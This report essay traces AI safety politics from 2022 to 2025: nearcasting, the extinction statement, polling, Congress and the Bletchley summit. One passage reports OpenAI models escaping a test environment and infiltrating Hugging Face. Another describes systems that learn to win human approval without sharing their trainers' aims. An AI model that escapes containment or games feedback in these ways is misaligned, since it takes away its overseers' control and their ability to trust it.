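# AI politics from 2022 to 2025 as a test of safety plans that held politics fixed

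## What AI safety planners assumed about politics in 2022

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. By 2022, a small field of researchers at nonprofits, universities and AI companies was studying how its arrival might go wrong. Many worried most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and is too capable for people to stop. Some worked on the technical problem, which they called alignment. Others worked on AI governance, which concerns what companies and governments should do.

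Any plan of this sort assumes something about politics, even if the planner never says so. In 2022 planners usually assumed that politics would stay as it was that year, when few politicians thought of AI as a possible catastrophe. This assumption soon became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. By the Paris summit of February 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and many governments had shifted their attention from catastrophic risk to investment and national advantage.

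In this report, the static-world assumption is the premise that everything except AI technology stays as it is at the time of planning. Some planners stated it, and others relied on it without saying so. Knowing who assumed what, and how firmly, helps in judging how well the assumption held up.

### Nearcasting

The most explicit version came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the field's work. Karnofsky started from the problem that an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop often does harm under another. Someone who fears a reckless rush wants investors and governments to hold back, while someone who fears that the wrong country will develop advanced AI first may want them to spend more. A funder who cannot tell who is right will have trouble deciding what to fund, and the question is hard to settle for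 a technology that may be decades off.

Karnofsky proposed setting aside questions about the distant future for a while and nearcasting instead. Nearcasting means answering the main strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He adapted the word from nowcasting. The website FiveThirtyEight used to nowcast elections by estimating who would win if the vote were held that day, which is easier than estimating who will win on the actual date.

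Karnofsky thought nearcasting was useful partly as a starting point. An analyst who knows what to do in the near case can then ask which differences in the real future should change the answer. He also thought near cases mattered in their own right, because if transformative AI does come soon, the world will resemble today's and there will be little time to think. And he expected to learn more from periodically asking what to do if transformative AI were just around the corner than from one long effort to refine a picture of its arrival in, say, 30 years. If the recommendations changed as the world changed, that would be a kind of feedback, though he declined to call it even "good" feedback. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" later on.

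He then worked through a nearcast about an imaginary AI company called Magma, a name he took from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same foundation. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Roughly, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down until it is very good at earning approval. The danger is that a system can learn to earn approval without sharing the aims of the people who give it. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without much fear that a competitor will deploy something similar and less safe in the meantime.

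Karnofsky stipulated that changes from the world of 2022 are otherwise "fairly minimal". In his scenario, deep learning has advanced, perhaps with new designs, but models still learn by trial and error, and nobody can say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it cannot yet fully automate science. Economic growth has not passed 30% a year (about ten times the present global rate), and no one can use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

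Except for that last condition, which concerns power as well as technology, every item is about machines or markets. No item covers legislation, elections, public opinion or relations between the United States and China. Karnofsky held these fixed by leaving them out, not by arguing that they would stay the same. The omission also affects the number in the scenario that looks most political, the 6 to 24 months. In his account, Magma can wait that long because it is ahead of its rivals in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as careful as it is. A law that made every company wait would also let Magma wait, but he did not mention one, nor did he consider a government that pressed Magma to hurry.

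A footnote suggests that Karnofsky left regulation unchanged because he found it hard to predict. He wrote that he trusted predictions about what technology will make possible more than predictions about which products people will end up using. His example of a hard case was the self-driving car, whose prospects depend on how the technology interacts with "the regulatory and economic environment". He also acknowledged that a world that has barely changed, with transformative AI a year away, implies an extremely abrupt transition, and he named this as a key respect in which reality would probably differ. He planned to relax the assumptions in later work.

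### An agency for Magma and some advice for governments

Even if Magma succeeds and its own systems are safe, somebody else may deploy dangerous ones. To address this problem, Karnofsky gave Magma a partner called IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name he modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit, which could monitor only the companies that agreed to it, to an agency backed by a treaty. In either form, its main asset is informal legitimacy. It has attracted very good people and makes well-argued recommendations, which governments have come to feel they should follow by default.

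Before anyone has a system that is both safe and transformative, Magma does alignment research, guards its models against theft, makes deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race, and shares what it learns about safety. IAIA monitors, encourages good practice and helps decide who can be trusted with which information, since knowledge about avoiding dangerous AI overlaps with knowledge about building powerful AI. Once Magma has systems it can trust, it uses them to reduce the danger from everyone else's. If that is not enough, IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects around the world by any means necessary, up to cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Karnofsky added that whoever takes such a message to a government should already know that government well, because it might conclude that it should deploy the most advanced AI it can before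 its rivals do.

Politics enters Karnofsky's scenario as an assumption. IAIA, the agency, is the one large element with no counterpart in 2022, and Karnofsky conceded that it was more speculative than Magma, the company. He assumed that both were competent, well-meaning and aware of this about each other, a setup he called "relatively rosy". He did not explain how such an agency would come to exist, who would pay for it, or why a president would listen to it. In other respects, he deliberately kept the political order fixed. He aimed for an end state in which the same governments oversaw the same populations, because he wanted a goal that many parties could accept and thought that improving on those arrangements was a task for the world as a whole.

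He did think policy could change, though. In another note he wrote that a policy change comes much more easily if people have already weighed its pros and cons and worked out the details, and if experts in governments and think tanks are ready to give good advice. He pointed out that all of this can be done in advance.

In February 2023 Karnofsky wrote about existing governments and said that most of the ways they might get involved in AI made him nervous. He had few suggestions for them, and the main one was to avoid premature action, including any big push to fund research that makes AI more capable. One reason was that nobody knew much about the situations the rules would have to fit. He also thought governments were "stickier" than companies, meaning that they have a much harder time getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense, so he preferred that they keep their options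 open.

Karnofsky also worried about what governments would do once they paid attention to AI. In the "caution" frame, AI could endanger everyone at once, and countries should consider cooperating to reduce the risk. In the "competition" frame, what matters is who builds powerful AI first. He had sympathy for both, but thought governments at the time favored the competition frame far too much.

Karnofsky's remaining suggestions were mostly about preparation. Governments could hire and train people able to weigh caution against competition. They could gather intelligence on AI capabilities abroad to learn whether a rival was close to something dangerous, and learning that it was not would be just as useful. They could fund alignment research through the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which together spend over $10 billion a year, and help AI companies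 protect their models from theft. He also suggested that voters not put terrible people in power. Karnofsky seems to have thought that governments might well act, and might act badly, so it is hard to read these suggestions as assuming that politics would stay fixed.

### What others in the field expected

The obvious place to check how typical he was is the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed knew the field, and 107 (47%) replied. It asked each for a "theory of victory", meaning their main high-level plan for how humanity might come through the development of transformative AI with good and lasting results. It also asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, how likely they thought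 an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI. An intermediate goal is narrower than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a particular project. The survey's equivalent from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

Rethink Priorities made only the design of the survey public and offered a summary of the answers on request, so the public material doesn't show what respondents thought, including how many were counting on governments. The survey listed 53 candidate goals, and over a hundred people answered its detailed questions about governing AI. The think tank still judged that a lack of strategic clarity was holding everyone back.

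One of the people behind the survey later wrote that it had been run before ChatGPT, and that events since then had greatly changed the work to be done in AI governance, for instance by opening policy windows. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal that was politically impossible can be adopted. The same person still recommended the report as an overview of the field, but warned that readers might notice odd omissions. The survey was only months old by then, so these remarks are evidence that a good part of the field's agenda had depended on the political conditions of autumn 2022, whether or not anyone had said so.

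On 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Marius Hobbhahn published *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a story about the coming decades that assumes transformative AI arrives around the mid-2030s. Officials in the story are overwhelmed from the start. They spend the 2020s dealing with scams, security holes, discrimination cases and liability disputes, and never pass any foundational law. The long-term risks of misaligned AI rarely reach the legislative agenda because voters have more pressing complaints. AI companies become as important as energy companies and can move their headquarters to whichever country treats them best, so politicians fear losing jobs and tax revenue. When AI safety does become a public issue, it becomes part of the culture wars. The left wants it to be about inequality and access, the right wants it to be about cybersecurity and the freedom of companies,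 and so much is added to every decent bill that little of its original purpose survives.

In the bleakest episode, set in the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and someone else uses it to design a lethal pathogen and releases it at the airport in Dubai. About 1,000 people die. The outbreak stops only because the disease kills its hosts faster than it can spread, and a slightly different pathogen might have killed up to two billion. Legislators pass nothing important, and within a week news coverage has shifted to other stories. The public of the 2030s does demand regulation of AI companies, much as it did of banks after 2008, but the laws governments pass in response achieve almost nothing.

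In Hobbhahn's story, public feeling shifts, parties take positions and statutes pass, but the outcome stays the same because the incentives of companies, voters and officials cancel out each change. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details and presented the story as an exercise. He admitted that he had not really thought much about what kind of regulation might pass before writing it, even though he was already thinking hard about AI. In April 2023 he decided that his timelines were too long and that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s might come before 2030. He left the politics more or less unchanged, and in a later look back he still named the timelines as the main thing he disagreed with.

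Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes on the psychology of long-term risks, thought politics was the weak part of Hobbhahn's forecast. He expected the public to worry more about harm from AI than Hobbhahn did, and he thought economic incentives were somewhat weaker and governments somewhat stronger. He was also not persuaded that the official response would be so badly aimed. He observed that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both how much people will care and how much governments can do. These questions have little to do with each other, so pessimism about each needs its own argument.

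Schubert had been making a broader version of this case since 2016 under the name "sleepwalk bias". He argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx did not expect the ruling classes to head off revolution with reforms, and people who predicted disaster from the year-2000 computer bug underestimated the effort that went into fixing it. Extending a trend is easier than working out how everyone will react to it. People also confuse predicting that something will happen with warning that it will happen unless someone acts. Critics offered counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than they expect to. One critic pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings,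 which is hard to gather.

A week after Hobbhahn's story, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) criticized the pessimists from a different angle. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss getting anyone to slow down as too ambitious. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected that trying to slow AI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. The essay also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who thought that if the careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

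Grace countered that societies often restrain other valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning without a major treaty. Separate national rules can add up to worldwide restraint if governments have similar reasons to be afraid.

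Grace also doubted that countries or companies were stuck in an arms race, and illustrated why with a game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Under these rules, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. The result changes if there is a 50% chance that building destroys everything, whether one player builds or both, so that each loses 10. If neither builds, each gets 0. If one builds alone, the builder can expect −1 (the loss of 1, plus an even chance of winning or losing 10) and the other player −10. If both build, each can expect −6. A player who thinks the other will build should therefore build too, since −6 is better than −10, but a player who thinks the other will hold back should also hold back, since 0 is better than −1. Grace said the numbers were made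 up, but the example shows that having a rival is not enough to create an arms race.

Two points in the essay bear on holding politics fixed. Geopolitics changes fairly often, Grace wrote, and public opinion can change a lot in a short time, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading. So even a delay of a year or two might be worthwhile, because a year is long enough for people to change their minds and allow further delay. Grace also argued, tentatively, that persuading people is not so hard. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10%. Taxi drivers and a make-up artist had been receptive to the subject, and Grace suspected that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community. This is thin evidence, because a stranger who agrees in conversation that superintelligent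 robots sound bad may never change a vote over it. But it was a reason to look into the question, and Grace complained that hardly anyone had.

### The politics there was to hold fixed

A planner who held politics fixed at the end of 2022 was assuming a world where governments had already begun to make AI policy. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, largely out of concern for safety and fundamental rights. China had begun to regulate particular uses of AI, starting with the algorithms that recommend content. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document about automated systems that threaten the public's rights. That same month the US government restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models, a very clear example of the competition frame. But there was no law aimed at the danger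 that Magma's engineers worry about, a very capable model that escapes human control. The people writing about that danger and the people writing AI policy had little to do with each other.

### Three readings of the static-world assumption

Someone who leaves politics out of a plan may mean any of several things by it, and evidence that refutes one may not count against another.

The assumption may be a forecast that, when transformative AI arrives, governments will be treating AI much as they did in 2022. This is the easiest reading to test. A binding law on catastrophic risk, a public body with real powers over AI companies, or a lasting rise in public alarm would count against it. If governments act and then undo what they did, the forecast is wrong about the years in between but might still hold when transformative AI arrives. It is also less likely to hold the longer transformative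 AI takes to arrive. Politics may well change little in the single year that Magma has to wait, but that is much less likely over 15 years. Hardly anyone in 2022 held this view in a pure form. Hobbhahn came closest, and even he expected plenty of political noise.

Alternatively, the assumption may be a simplification, like calculating the load on a bridge in still air before adding the wind. Karnofsky's description of nearcasting fits this reading best, since he offered it as a starting point and said in advance where reality would probably depart from it. Political change does not refute a simplification, but it would count against the planners if their advice depended heavily on the politics they left out. If a law held every company to the same safety tests, Magma might get a longer delay than the assumed 6 to 24 months and lose none of its lead. If a government decided that it was in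 a race, Magma might get no delay at all. A plan that works with 24 months of preparation may be useless if there are only two. It would also count against the planners if they never repeated the exercise, because someone still working from a 2022 nearcast in 2024 is using it as a forecast, probably without noticing.

A planner may also leave politics out as a precaution, counting on no help from any government and choosing measures that work without it. These are lab-internal measures, the safety work that an AI company can do by itself, such as alignment research, testing and security. Karnofsky's wariness of early regulation partly reflects this caution. A wave of helpful legislation would be a pleasant surprise to such a planner, but it would not show that the approach was wrong. A critic would have to show that planners gave up a lot by following it, or that it was less cautious than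 it looked.

Planning for no government help would have been harmful if governments had briefly been willing to help people with detailed proposals, and the planners had none ready because they had not expected to be asked. Grace made a related complaint, that if everyone who worries about AI assumes governments will not act, few of them will ask. The assumption is also less cautious than it looks if governments can do worse than nothing. A state that funds a race, or stops others from making safety rules, leaves a company worse off than a state that ignores AI, so a cautious planner should allow for that too. Measures inside a lab might also be too weak alone, because a careless competitor can ignore them. Karnofsky seems to have suspected this, since he gave Magma an agency to work with.

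## The extinction-risk statement of May 2023

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, senior politicians in London, Washington and Brussels were discussing human extinction from AI, often in response to a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, came up with the idea of limiting the statement to one sentence.

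The list of notable signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader at Meta signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Other signatories include several AI professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook.

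The center wanted to make the subject easier to raise. It wrote in a preamble longer than the statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In its online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it hoped to bring these risks further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

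Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had asked for much more in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that over 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter called on every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. If the labs did not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not trying to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

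The May statement was much easier to sign than the letter because it had no demands, no deadline and, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted, no specifics on how AI could cause extinction. The newsletter post *Extinction risk* pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement but not the letter, and that few chief executives were volunteering to slow down. Their signatures are good evidence of what they were willing to say in public, but little evidence of what rules they would have accepted.

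### How the idea reached officials

ChatGPT gave officials a reason to think about AI. It had more than 100 million users by January 2023, and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife (Murray 2023). GPT-4 followed in March. On 30 March, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the pause letter understated the danger and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Jean-Pierre laughed when Doocy asked whether everyone on Earth was going to die (Asher 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). Five days later, a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*).

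On 4 May Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. The administration was mainly concerned with present problems such as algorithmic discrimination. But in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official said that addressing them would also provide a basis for handling much more powerful systems later.

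Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He said that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted a 2015 line in which Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs.

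Eight days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The White House had just published a research plan that called for work on the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both documents came out before the extinction statement, so it cannot have caused them. The statement gave officials a sentence to quote on a subject they had already begun to take up.

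Sunak said the government was looking "very carefully" at the statement, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. In June he announced the summit that Britain would hold at Bletchley Park. In Washington, Jean-Pierre now acknowledged that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time. She would not say whether Biden thought it could lead to extinction, according to the newsletter item *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (2023). National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said the government took the issue "extremely seriously", Fox News reported. On 1 June Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that some scientists he had met were very worried AI could overtake human thinking.

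Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went furthest. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023), she read the whole sentence to the European Parliament and proposed a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. In the same passage she promised to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. The speech comfortably combined Karnofsky's "caution" and "competition" frames. Officials had stopped treating the question as a joke, though none of these remarks committed a government to anything.

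### Objections to the statement

Many critics worked on harms that AI was already causing, and they thought talk of extinction would distract people from those harms. The pause letter had drawn the same complaint. Its first reference was a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly rejected the letter within days. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies deploying AI and the people those companies were hurting.

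The Center for AI Safety replied that society had to deal with both kinds of risk and that some remedies would help with both. It supported proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to make developers liable for harm and to let people override automated decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. So the objection looks weak as a claim about the public. It may still be right about legislatures, which have little time for hearings and bills, but the experiments did not test that.

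Other critics suspected the companies' motives. An executive who warns that AI could end the world is also advertising how powerful his product is, and expensive safety rules can keep smaller competitors out. This is a good reason to discount what the chief executives said, but a weaker one to discount Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, or the many academics who had no AI to sell.

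The objection persisted in 2026, when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want one because they were spending money so quickly. Republicans in Congress also dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Either suspicion could be correct. But critics in 2023 thought the companies were exaggerating the danger to promote AI, while critics in 2026 thought they were doing so to get out of an expensive race. If self-interest can explain both promoting AI and calling for a slowdown, the companies' behaviour will rarely be evidence against that explanation.

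The objection about evidence was stronger in 2023. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told senators in a written statement that most doomsday scenarios depended on developing a "God-like AI". The case for extinction risk did rest mainly on theoretical arguments and on expert surveys like those Grace had cited. The usual reply was that even a small chance would justify precautions. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that if the chance was one in a thousand, events that unlikely still happen.

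In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment that summer, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. This shows that a leading company can lose control of its models for a time, which is one step in the argument for extinction risk. Nobody has observed the several other steps in that argument.

### What the public thought

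Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | US adults surveyed | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
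| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared and then stayed at that level, which counts against any forecast from 2022 that opinion would not move. People were not necessarily afraid of extinction, since the survey question was about AI in daily life.

Questions about extinction have given less dramatic results. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In June 2025 the figure was 43%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023 found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, and the Center for AI Safety included that figure in its press release. People more readily agree that a threat exists than say they are worried about it, which may explain some of the gap.

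Campaigners have easily found large majorities for regulation in polls. Torres's flyer *AI Safety Briefing* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup figure that 80% of people support safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, and a Future of Life Institute figure that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe. The flyer omits the question wording and sample sizes. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that a dangerous technology should be safe.

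Very few people mention AI unless pollsters bring it up. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and about 1% of answers concerned AI in the figures that advocates were citing in mid-2026. In February 2025, Pew asked people to rate 24 national problems, and AI was not among them. Hobbhahn was roughly right that voters would have more pressing complaints. Politicians who supported AI safety rules had little reason to expect voters to punish or reward them for it.

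### From the statement to Congress

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made another public appeal, a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. The only public appeal they had signed was the May 2023 statement, which contained no demands.

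Members of Congress were slower to take up the subject than the British government. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, signed the 2023 statement and was still worried a year later, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army, then warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). His colleague Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of such a system. Lawmakers' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable just months before, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

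By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The count appears to come from the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on preparedness for AGI, according to Legis1. When the total was 39, it included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Advocates who cite the count say it doubles about every five and a half months, but this can't be true of the whole period. Growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings, which over about 40 months is one roughly every 13 months.

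A member of Congress can be counted as taking AGI seriously without worrying about loss of control. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) used one AI model to research every member's statements and another to score them, and found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. Seven of those Roe named were mostly or only worried about losing a race to China. The first model found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members.

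*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), a newer count made in November 2026 after the midterm elections, found that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, graded the statements, and Amram checked almost all the senators but fewer of the representatives. The criterion is looser than in the earlier count, so the jump from 40 to 162 does not measure growth. Members who see a danger also disagree on the remedy. *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a NOTUS survey of members' statements and bills, found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans wanting the government not to intervene.

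### Was there a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that nothing like this would happen in time. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* started from a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Most people can recognize smoke, but they look at others before deciding whether to react. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

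Yudkowsky thought there would never be such a signal for AGI. Leading researchers would not call AGI imminent until they could see how to build it with the tools they had, and by then it would be very late. So people would have to act while doing so was still embarrassing. If he was right, planners had good reason to expect little from governments.

The statement contradicts the part about embarrassment. The center wanted to make the danger easier to discuss, and within four months the president of the European Commission had read the statement to the European Parliament. Some experts also changed their minds in public while there were still years left to prepare. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but by the spring of 2023 he no longer did.

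But Yudkowsky's claim was about common knowledge that AGI was close and that it was time to act. The statement's signatories did not say when the danger would come or what anyone should do about it. Many of them also went back to work on more capable models, which weakened the statement as an alarm.

September 2026 was a harder test. On September 3, OpenAI's president said its new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same day, Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for a slower pace, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. Dozens of lawmakers promoted proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan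 Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the situation "scary stuff" on daytime television.

If anything counts as a fire alarm for AI, this should. Yet WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no bill in the House looked close to becoming law before members left to campaign. People could now say they were worried about AI, and many powerful people did, but they still could not agree that there was an emergency. A planner who took Yudkowsky's advice not to wait for that agreement would have lost nothing,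 as long as the planner also noticed that officials had started asking what to do.

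## The Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes

Karnofsky gave his imaginary company an agency to work with but did not explain how one might be created. In Britain, a similar body developed from Sunak's meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023. Sunak persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The officials belonged to a task force the government had set up a month earlier and modelled on its Covid-19 vaccine unit. No other government had such an agreement with the leading companies.

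Two people who knew about the meeting told TIME that Sunak also asked the three men why they had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety published the statement six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had heard about it early or he asked the question later than the two sources remembered. He also invited the three men to an AI safety summit to be held that November.

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, just before he met Biden at the White House. Britain had some claim to host it because Google DeepMind is based in London. Sunak also hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory (ITV News, *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*, 2023), but he got neither.

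### What the countries signed

About 150 people, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined it a year later.

The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", or misalignment, among the possible causes. This concern had barely reached policymakers in 2022, but the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia had now all approved a text that included it.

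The declaration was not binding, so a government could sign it without changing anything at home. The countries used verbs such as "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", usually qualified by "as appropriate", and agreed that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They also recognised the value of "pro-innovation" regulation.

Many people had not expected China to sign. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some had said Britain shouldn't invite China, and others that it would never get an agreement. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China only a year before. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that the two countries would treat AI purely as a race would not have predicted that both would sign a warning about losing control of it. China's signature was valuable because countries need to agree on what a danger is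 before they can negotiate a treaty about it.

The Bletchley declaration did not commit China or the United States to give anything up, and cooperation with China did not extend to testing, the one practical matter. On the second day a smaller group met to agree on how to test new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or divisions of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sunak called the governments "like-minded". The group did not include China or any Chinese company.

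### What the summit started

The governments in the smaller group said they planned to build their own ability to test AI models, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Until then, almost everyone who tested a new model for dangers had worked for the company that wanted to sell it. Britain turned its task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Vice President Harris announced an American institute the same week, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI.

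The countries also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as von der Leyen had done in her September speech. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes an advisory panel with experts from 30 nations, the EU and the United Nations. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, by 100 independent experts, followed in January 2025, as Greenberg reported in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit*. Governments now had a common account of the evidence, though none had promised to act on it.

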